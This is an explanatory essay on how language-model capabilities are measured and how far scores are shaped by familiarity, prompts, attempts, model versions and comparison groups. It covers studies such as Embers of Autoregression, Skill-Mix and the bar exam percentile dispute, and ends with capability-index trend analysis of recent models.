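In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the training objective and used it to predict where GPT-4 would fail. They reasoned that a model trained to predict the next word of internet text should do better on common tasks than on rare ones of the same complexity, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.

One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common online than the rest, because 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

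| Shift | GPT-4's success at decoding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 13 | About 50% |
| Every other shift | Below 3% |

Difficulty can't explain this pattern, because someone who can decode a message by counting back three letters can also count back two. The cipher test is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiarity than base-9 addition is.

The prediction about likely answers comes from a rule of probability:

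$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second is how common that message is. A perfect decoder would find only one message that fits, so the second factor would make no difference. When a model can't determine some letters with certainty, several candidates remain, and it will tend to choose the most common one.

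GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages whose letters had been shifted 13 places when the messages were normal sentences, but only 13% when they were unlikely strings of words. With a shift of 12, it decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Some of the other pairs of tasks are less clear-cut. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse, but people would probably find reverse order harder too, because they learn the alphabet forwards. McCoy and colleagues included a useful control, sorting numbers. Ascending and descending order are about equally common in web text, and GPT-4 did almost equally well at both (82% and 80%), so it did not have a general problem with sorting backwards.

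They claim only that GPT-4 did worse on the rare tasks than on the common ones, not that it was incapable of them. They mostly used simple prompts and expected better prompts to raise the scores. Because GPT-4's training data is secret, they had to use public web text to estimate how common each task was. In that text, a shift of 13 is by far the most common, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. Frequency predicted which shifts GPT-4 could decode, but not the exact order of its scores.

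These predictions gave only a direction, not expected scores, so they can't be used to calculate a residual. But they were based on how GPT-4 was trained, and they were right, so GPT-4 behaved on these tasks much as a next-word predictor should.

### Blocks with misleading names

Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University tested planning by asking GPT-4 to solve 600 problems about rearranging three to five coloured blocks into a stack (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*). The prompt stated all the rules, for example that you can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it.

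They then gave GPT-4 the same problems with the names changed. In one version, "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". In another, the names were random letters and digits.

| Help in the prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 210 of 600 | 1 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| One worked example | 206 of 600 | 26 of 600 | 12 of 600 |
| Worked example with every step explained | 214 of 600 | 54 of 600 | Not given |

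A conventional planning program does equally well whatever the names are. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from matching patterns rather than reasoning about the rules.

Feedback did not help much with the renamed problems either. The researchers took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each version and let a checking program point out its errors for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the 50 with ordinary names but only 5 with misleading ones.

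People are a fairer comparison than a planning program, which attaches no meaning to words. In the same study, 39 of 50 people solved a problem with ordinary names, but that result doesn't show how they would do with misleading ones. Most people would probably find it much harder to plan a series of "attacks" and "feasts" than to imagine moving blocks, because the ordinary names remind them of things they already know about objects.

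The results are good evidence that GPT-4 relied on the everyday meanings of the words even when the prompt contained every rule it needed. They are weaker evidence that it could not plan at all, because a person might also rely on those meanings.

### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others think. In these stories, a character does not know something that the reader knows. For example, a person reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn and has not looked inside. To say what the person thinks is in the bag, the reader has to keep the person's belief separate from the facts.

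In February 2023, the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent OpenAI models could solve most of these stories, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged without anyone intending it. Later that month, Ullman (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that small changes to the stories made the model fail. In one altered story, the bag was transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that the person would believe the label.

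This change should make the story no harder for people, and perhaps easier, since the person in the story can see the truth. Ullman argued that testers should start out sceptical and give such failures more weight than a high average score.

Ullman's tests came before GPT-4's release, so they are not evidence about it. Kosinski replied with a stricter test, published in 2024. Each of its 40 tasks had eight versions, including some in which the character knows the truth, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children had in earlier studies.

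That answers the simplest version of the objection, since a model that always chose the false belief would have failed every task. It does not show how GPT-4 handles other changes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4 matched people on standard false-belief stories, but that its training data probably included them. It also cites a study in which GPT-4 passed a classic story about what one character thinks another believes, but sometimes failed reworded versions.

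The same survey describes research from 2025 into why models fail Ullman's versions. Many of the errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out the physical consequences, such as that people can see into a transparent bag. This suggests that part of the problem was working out what the character could see, and that the models may have been better at tracking beliefs than their answers indicated.

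### Combining skills at random

All these tests start with a familiar task and make it less familiar. Skill-Mix tries to show directly that a model has produced something its training text did not contain. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, made a list of 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. The test works like this:

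1. Choose $k$ skills and one topic at random.
2. Give the model a definition and an example of each skill.
3. Ask for a short text on the topic that uses all $k$ skills, in at most $k-1$ sentences, and let the model revise its first answer.
4. Give one point for each skill, one for keeping to the topic, one for making sense and one for length.

In one example, GPT-4 had to write about duelling using a metaphor, everyday physics, a statistical argument and self-serving bias (taking credit for success and blaming failure on something else). Its duellist called the fight a "dance with steel" and said victory was as certain as a falling object reaching the ground. They claimed to be nimble because most famous duellists are, and said only uneven ground could cause a defeat. The test is hard for people too, and the researchers took more than seven minutes per question when they tried it with four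 skills.

For each value of $k$, they gave GPT-4 100 random combinations, with three attempts at each, and counted the best attempt. The table shows how often it got full marks:

| Marking rule | Five skills | Six skills |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 36% | 29% |
| No credit for a skill that the text mentions by name | 24% | 19% |
| The same, without the 17 most common skills | 12% | 8% |

GPT-3.5 scored 4% with five skills under the original rule and zero under the stricter ones.

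#### The counting argument

The argument that GPT-4 went beyond its training text is based on the strictest results. Removing the 17 most common skills leaves 84. There are about 31 million ways to choose five of them, and with 100 topics that makes about 3.1 billion possible tasks.

To estimate how many of these combinations the training text contained, Yu and colleagues used RedPajama, a public collection of training text with about 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the expected number of passages containing a particular combination is

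$$p_s^{k} \times p_t \times L$$

where $p_s$ is the average frequency of a skill, $p_t$ is the average frequency of a topic, and $L$ is the number of sentences. With their estimates and five skills, this comes to

$$0.0144^{5} \times 0.0022 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \approx 0.07$$

So at most about 7% of the combinations appeared anywhere in the text, and GPT-4 got full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, at least 5 of those 12 percentage points must come from combinations it had not seen. With six skills, the expected number falls to 0.001, so almost all of the 8% on which GPT-4 got full marks would be new.

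Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was more than a "stochastic parrot", critics' term for a model that only stitches together pieces of its training text. They found no similar evidence for any other model at the time.

#### How well the argument holds

The calculation with five skills is sensitive to the amount of training text. RedPajama has 1.2 trillion tokens, while the leaked figure for GPT-4 is about 13 trillion, including repeats. If GPT-4 was trained on ten times as much distinct text as RedPajama contains, the expected number would be 0.7 instead of 0.07, and GPT-4 could in theory have seen every combination it got right.

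The sample is also small. Only about 39% of random sets of five skills avoid the common ones. If the 12% comes from the original 100 combinations, it therefore represents about five successes in 40 combinations, which is consistent with a true rate from 4% to 27%.

With six skills the argument is stronger. Ten times as much text would raise the expected number from 0.001 to 0.01, still well below GPT-4's success rate of 0.08. But Yu and colleagues measured the frequencies in passages of three sentences, while answers with six skills could have five, which leaves more room for skills. If the frequencies rose in proportion to length, the expected number would rise from 0.001 to about 0.035. The argument holds with either correction alone but not with both, which would raise the number to about 0.4.

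The assumption that skills occur independently may also be wrong. Some probably occur together more often than chance would predict, as metaphors and other literary devices might. The researchers checked this only for pairs of skills, because checking larger groups would take too much computation.

On the other hand, the argument strongly favours the sceptic by assuming that GPT-4 could reproduce any combination it had seen even once among trillions of tokens. A real model would fail on many of them. Skill-Mix is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 produced new combinations, but not the guarantee that Yu and colleagues claim.

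The grading adds further uncertainty because GPT-4 marked its own answers. The researchers noticed that models tended to favour answers from their own model family, though GPT models did so less than Meta's LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 marked even more generously, giving GPT-4 full marks on 63% of five-skill tasks, compared with 36% when GPT-4 marked itself.

When five language researchers marked the same five answers, they disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average, so human marking was not an easy alternative. The researchers were stricter than the models about whether a text made sense, which suggests that GPT-4's scores are somewhat too high. GPT-4 also judged how often each skill occurs in ordinary text, so its mistakes could affect both sides of the comparison.

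#### What new combinations imply

A model can combine skills in new ways without doing better than its training would predict. Skill-Mix grew out of a theory by Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal, which assumes that ordinary text mixes skills at random. If so, a model that gets better at predicting such text must also get better at combining skills, including in combinations it has never seen. Under their theory, the number of skills a model can combine roughly doubles when the model becomes ten times larger.

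If the theory is right, next-token prediction should produce new combinations as models grow. In that case, GPT-4's result counts against the view that such training can only produce imitation, but it does not show that GPT-4 did better than its training would predict.

### Later models on the same kinds of test

The failures described above are from GPT-4 as it was in 2023. Many of them disappeared in later models, mostly after developers began training models specifically to reason.

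In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3%. On the same two tasks, o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%.

o1-preview still showed some effects of familiarity. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", it again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. Its accuracy at decoding a shift cipher fell from 92% on the most likely messages to 47% on the least likely. It scored almost the same when forming acronyms from the second letters of words as from the first, but it used far more tokens, so a rare task can still be harder for a model that has learned to get it right.

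The change in planning was even larger. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested newer models on planning problems from a 2023 competition, using both ordinary and disguised names.

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-5 kept about three quarters of its successes when the names changed. The researchers think the improvement probably came from GPT-5's training for reasoning problems. If so, the earlier failures were due to how GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 were trained, not to a permanent limit of language models.

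By then, the disguise had become less effective. From the reasoning that Google's Gemini models write out, the researchers found that the models consistently recognised the disguised block-stacking problems. But the models never recognised Childsnack, a problem about making and serving sandwiches, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 40 of its 45 disguised versions. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 31. So recognising familiar problems can't fully explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's results.

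Any fixed test eventually becomes familiar, and ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning benchmarks, has tried to slow this down. Its earlier benchmarks used coloured-grid puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully designed puzzles like these lose value as developers collect training data aimed at them. The new benchmark uses small interactive worlds, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes plans for hundreds of them, all new to the models. A model has to explore each world, work out the goal for itself and plan how to reach it.

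The scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. This directly tests whether an unfamiliar task is simply hard for everyone. According to ARC Prize, people could solve all the environments when the benchmark came out in March 2026, while the leading AI models scored under 1%.

By November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. The low scores in March were therefore poor evidence of a lasting limit. Outside observers cannot tell from the higher scores how much of the improvement came from a more general ability to learn and how much from practice on similar games, because OpenAI could have trained the model on interactive games of its own.

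## How prompts, model versions and comparison groups change a score

The test setup alone changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by about 30 points, enough to put a model well above or well below its forecast. GPT-4's most famous result, its bar exam score, also depends on the test setup, and its percentile depends on who else sat the exam.

### The bar exam percentile

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, has 400 points, half from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from eight written tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile but gave no source for the conversion.

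*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers ran the exam. Their draft gave GPT-4's total score as 297 and mentioned the percentile only in a footnote. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, so the researchers used a chart from Illinois, which had a similar exam of its own.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected that GPT-4's reported 90th percentile matches the Illinois percentile chart for February 2019. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. On the latest July chart available, GPT-4's score was at about the 68th percentile.

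July candidates include repeaters too, about 23% of them nationally, so Martínez also estimated how first-time candidates score. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. The examiners scale the written half to have the same average, which makes the average total 287.6. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

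$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}$$

Here $x$ is the pass mark, $\mu$ is the average score, and $z$ is the point on a standard bell curve where the share of people below it equals the exam's failure rate. Martínez's percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4 scored 10.4 points above the average, or 0.29 standard deviations, which is the 62nd percentile.

The last comparison was with people who passed. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, so GPT-4's percentile among the rest is

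$$\frac{62 - 31}{100 - 31} \approx 45\%$$

(Martínez's paper gives this figure as the 48th percentile in some places and the 45th in others. The calculation supports the 45th.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
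| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures are the most reliable alternative to OpenAI's because they come from a published chart and don't depend on an assumption about the shape of the curve.

In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile in response to an early version of Martínez's paper. They called the figure conservative because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set later students back. But neither point is a reason to prefer February candidates, since Martínez's July chart is from 2018, also before the pandemic, and uses the same GPT-4 score.

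The dispute over comparison groups has little bearing on whether GPT-4 did better than its training would predict. GPT-3.5 scored 213, and GPT-4 scored 85 points higher, whichever group it is compared with. Anyone calculating a residual should therefore forecast the score, not the percentile.

### Which parts of the score held up

The written half of the 298 is the less reliable part. Official graders have a detailed marking guide for each question, and they practise on 30 essays until they agree on standards. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from Maryland, and nobody knows what marks those samples received. The people who graded GPT-4's answers were lawyers but reported no training in marking this exam, and they did not mark blind at first. They later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks were the same or higher.

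Martínez did not mark the essays again, so these criticisms make the score of 140 uncertain but don't show that it was too high. If it was 9 points too high, GPT-4's written work would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th, but GPT-4 would still have passed comfortably.

GPT-4's multiple-choice score barely changed when Martínez ran the questions 50 times, with two prompts and five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The score averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% in the original study, and temperature made no significant difference.

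The 95% confidence interval for that average, 74.7% to 76.4%, is too narrow for predicting GPT-4's score on another bar exam. It is about as wide as it would be for 10,000 different questions, but the 10,000 answers covered only 200. With 200 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so the score on a new exam could be 6 points higher or lower.

Martínez then compared two more prompts. One consisted only of "Please answer the following question". The other included a statement that GPT-4 was taking the bar exam, a layout for the answer, and sample questions with explanations.

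| Prompt | Correct answers | Scaled score | Percentile among first-time candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 70.9% | 150 | 64th |
| Tailored | 79.5% | 164 | 87th |

The prompt alone made a difference of 8.6 percentage points, more than the 7.5 points by which McAleese's forecast missed GPT-4's MMLU score.

### Better prompts on medical questions

A larger study of elicitation used MedQA, a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score from 81.4% to 90.2% without training it further. Their method, Medprompt, has four steps:

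1. Have GPT-4 write out its reasoning on a set of practice questions, and keep only the cases where it reaches the right answer.
2. For each test question, find the five most similar practice questions and put them in the prompt with that reasoning.
3. Ask the test question five times, shuffling the order of the options each time.
4. Take the most common answer.

Medprompt eliminated nearly half of GPT-4's errors. The written reasoning helped most, adding 3.4 points.

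Trying many prompts on the same questions can produce one that suits only those questions. Nori and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside 20% of each of their nine medical benchmarks until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on the held-out questions and 90.6% on the others, so the gain did not come from tuning the prompt to the test. Their prompting method also added 7.3 points on average in other subjects, including law, accounting and philosophy.

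The 81.4% came from an earlier study, so a change in the model between the two studies could explain part of the gain. A comparison within the new study avoids this problem. With the same number of examples and one attempt per question, GPT-4 scored 83.8% when medical experts had written the reasoning in the examples and 86.9% when GPT-4 had written it.

The 90.2% score is a better estimate of what GPT-4 can do, but a forecast fitted to models with simple prompts should be compared with the 81.4% score. OpenAI's own results may contain a similar mismatch. For GSM8K, its table lists five worked examples for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but lists chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, only for GPT-4, so some of GPT-4's 34.9-point lead may come from the prompt.

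The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

OpenAI allowed GPT-4 ten attempts at each Codeforces problem, so a forecast based on single attempts would be far too low.

### Expressing the gains as training compute

An extra 9 points on a medical exam is hard to compare with an extra 9 on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique:

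$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

$C$ is the compute used to train the model, and $C'$ is the compute a model without the technique would need to match the improved score.

One of their examples is chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K. It improved the score of the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens, so

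$$C = 6 \times (62 \times 10^{9}) \times (780 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

$$C' = 6 \times (540 \times 10^{9}) \times (780 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The gain is therefore about 9, and possibly more, since the prompt helped more than the extra compute did.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers taught to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on maths and factual questions with about a twentieth of the training compute. It did not improve at translation, although it had a translation tool.

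In another case, a program called LATS made GPT-3.5 try several solutions to each coding problem, test them and reflect on its failures. With this help, GPT-3.5 scored higher on HumanEval than GPT-4 did with a basic prompt, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem. Someone who compared only those two scores would conclude that the older model was better.

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used may have chosen benchmarks that made a technique look better. The measure is also unreliable when extra training compute barely helps, because then even a modest improvement looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. For one combination of techniques on competition maths, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, which they did not trust.

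Their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting also fell sharply when they used different data. Google had trained PaLM on too little text for its size, so the largest version was a weak baseline. With newer models from Anthropic, the gain was 1.2 on MMLU and 2 on HellaSwag.

The compute-only curve predicted that GPT-4 would score about 83% on MMLU. If testers used a technique on GPT-4 that they had not used on the earlier models, the forecast should rise by an amount that depends on the technique's compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 1.2 would raise it to about 84%, and a gain of 5 would raise it to about 90%.

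*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same idea to the whole field. It estimates that developers' growing use of compute and better pre-training methods are together equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold each year, or more than thirtyfold with post-training improvements included. This implies that post-training contributes a factor of about three a year. This average cannot be used to correct an individual score, because the gain varies so much from task to task.

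### RLHF and later kinds of post-training

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of its exams to GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams moved in both directions:

| Exam (multiple-choice questions) | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
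| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| AMC 12 (competition maths) | 20.0% | 32.0% |

Many of these changes could be chance. The AMC 12 has only 25 questions, so its 12-point rise is three more correct answers.

The averages are good evidence that GPT-4 got the knowledge and skill for these questions from pre-training. A forecast of multiple-choice exam scores based on pre-training compute can therefore leave out RLHF without losing much accuracy.

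The finding does not extend to written answers, which make up half of the bar exam. OpenAI did not compare the two models on those because its method probably favoured a model that had learned to follow instructions. The multiple-choice prompt may also have hidden a benefit of RLHF. It included several solved questions with explanations, which showed the pre-trained model what to do. Without them, that model might have done much worse.

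How much post-training helps depends on what the tester measures. Davidson and colleagues looked at InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model based on GPT-3 that had both RLHF and training on sample answers. Its compute-equivalent gain was above 3,900 when measured by how often people preferred its answers, but there was no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

From 2024 onwards, OpenAI and others released reasoning models with a different kind of post-training. Developers used reinforcement learning to reward the models for correct answers, often on maths and coding problems that a program can check, and the models learned to reason at length before answering. If Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold saving in pre-training compute is roughly right, a forecast that counts only pre-training compute will usually be too low for a reasoning model, especially in maths and coding. The tester also has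 to fix how long the model may reason, since the same model can score differently when allowed to reason for longer.

### Several models called GPT-4

The results that people attribute to "GPT-4" come from several versions:

| Version | Results | Available to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model, before RLHF | MMLU and other standard benchmarks | Not generally |
| Snapshot from 16 December 2022 | Biology olympiad semifinal | No |
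| "Non-final" snapshot from 23 February 2023 | Written exam answers | No |
| Snapshot from 1 March 2023 | Multiple-choice exam answers | Only if it was the version released that month |
| Preliminary version | Katz and colleagues' bar exam | No |
| Early version given to Microsoft | "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" | No |

Some of these may be the same model under different descriptions. The version label can also disappear as a finding spreads. In the abstract of their bar exam draft, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues called the model "a preliminary version of GPT-4", but in the abstract of the final paper (2024) they called it only "GPT-4".

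A different version does not always mean a different score. Martínez's multiple-choice result almost exactly matched the one from the preliminary version.

After March 2023, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-4 and then successors with similar names, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. A test of GPT-4o is not a retest of the model that took the bar exam. OpenAI has not published the weights (parameter values) of any of these models, so outsiders can test a version only while OpenAI or a partner such as Microsoft keeps it running. After a version is retired, outsiders can study only its published scores and any saved answers.

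Testers who want to repeat an experiment on GPT-4 should first find a dated version that is still in service and check when it will be shut down. Models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.1 405B, don't need these checks, because anyone who has kept a copy can run the same model years later.

### What to report with a score

A score is useful for calculating a residual only if another tester could repeat the test and run the comparison models in the same way. That requires nine pieces of information:

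| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact dated name, and whether it is the pre-trained or the post-trained model |
| Date | The days on which the test ran |
| Prompt | The full text, including system instructions and worked examples, and the temperature |
| Attempts | The number per question, and how the final answer was chosen |
| Tools | Search, code execution or any other program the model could use, or "none" |
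| Budget | The limit on reasoning length, time or cost per question |
| Scoring rule | What counts as correct, who or what graded the answers, and whether grading was blind |
| Comparison group | For models, their versions and test conditions; for people, which candidates and which sitting |
| Confidence interval | The range, the number of questions and runs, and whether it allows for a different set of questions |

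## Judging whether a later model is ahead of trend

Training compute figures are scarce for recent closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so observers often compare a new model with the trend over time instead of with its training recipe. They combine its scores on many benchmarks into a capability index, draw a line through earlier models' index values over time, and measure how far above the line the new model lies.

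The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was about five months ahead of the trend set by Anthropic's earlier models. This is good evidence of a jump, but weak evidence that the model did better than its training would predict, because you can't tell from a release date how much compute or what methods Anthropic used.

### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

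No single benchmark can support a trend over many years, because leading models eventually score near the top. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that this usually takes one to three years. A long trend line has to combine old, easy tests with new, hard ones, and few models have been tested on all of them.

Item response theory makes this possible. It comes from educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. The theory places students' abilities and questions' difficulties on the same scale, and assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the idea to whole benchmarks:

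$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2. Model A scores 90% on the easier one and 50% on the harder one, so the harder one must be 11 points more difficult. Model B took only the harder one and scored 73%, which makes it 5 points more capable than A. The formula then predicts B's score on the benchmark it never took:

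$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2 \times 16}} \approx 96\%$$

Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so a program estimates them together with the capabilities, using all the scores. Epoch AI's method gives each model a best estimate and a range of plausible values.

Two of Epoch AI's benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes:

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
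|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models close to its difficulty, but it is nearly useless for separating much stronger ones. By the formula, a model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 98.5% and one 25 points above should score 99.5%, a difference that ordinary noise would hide.

This procedure produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which includes 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation does not use release dates or training compute, so comparing the index with either avoids the circularity of predicting scores from compute estimates that were themselves based on scores.

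A single number makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which is mostly the case. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the two cover different subjects. But *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four separate skills instead of one because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for models. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

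The spacing of the points is also open to doubt. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. A different spacing would leave the models in the same order, but it could change the trend by turning a straight line into a curve or removing a bend.

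### How Anthropic tested for a bend

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, suggests using it to detect rapid accelerations, such as those AI systems might cause by automating AI research. Anthropic adopted the method for that purpose. Under its safety policy, AI automation would cross a risk threshold if it doubled the pace of progress. Finding no acceleration would rule this out, but if there is one, someone still has to find out whether AI caused it.

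Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few benchmarks and models connect the public data to the internal data, so AECI values are not directly comparable with public ECI values. Outsiders can follow the method but can't reproduce the numbers without the internal scores.

The test has four steps:

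1. For each Anthropic model, take the settings that give the highest AECI value.
2. Keep only the models that set a new company record.
3. Choose one of those models as a breakpoint, and fit one straight line to the period before it and another to the period after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

Anthropic repeated this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3:

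| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points per year) | Later slope (points per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope hardly changes, so nearly all the disagreement is about the later one. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so an error of 2 points in either model's value changes the slope by about 12 points a year. The figure of 4.3 is very sensitive to such errors, and even 1.86 depends on a handful of models.

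### How far ahead the model was

A simpler measure is the model's distance above a single line. Anthropic gave this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days after Mythos Preview. The line runs through eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above it. Dividing the residual by the slope converts it to time:

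$$\frac{5.8}{13.6} \times 12 \approx 5.1 \text{ months}$$

Opus 4.7 was less than a month ahead, which Anthropic considers within the normal variation.

*Over eight months of progress in two* gives a much larger figure in its title. It multiplies the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by the steepest ratio, 4.3, to get 8.6 months of progress. That total includes the two months of progress expected anyway. Calculated the same way, the single line gives about 7 months.

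The residual also depends on which date is used for the model. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. At the old rate, six weeks adds about 1.6 points, so dating the model from February would raise the residual to about 7.4. But the earlier models would also have to be dated from their first internal use, and their delays may have been shorter or just as long.

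### How stable the result is

To calculate error bars, Anthropic repeated the whole fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bar covers the middle 95% of the results. If a model's value depended on a few unusual benchmarks, that value would drop whenever the random selection left them out, and the error bar would be wide.

In June, Anthropic gave the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview a value of 158.9, with an interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Applying that margin to the residual of 5.8 gives a range of 3.1 to 9.7 points, or roughly three to nine months. So Mythos Preview was probably above the line, but how far above is very uncertain. The real uncertainty is larger than this range, which treats the line itself as exact.

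Random subsets can't correct a bias that most of the benchmarks share. For example, if coding is overrepresented in Anthropic's internal tests, it will be overrepresented in almost every random 80% of them too. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, which avoids choosing tests to suit the result. It still names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, and accepts that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

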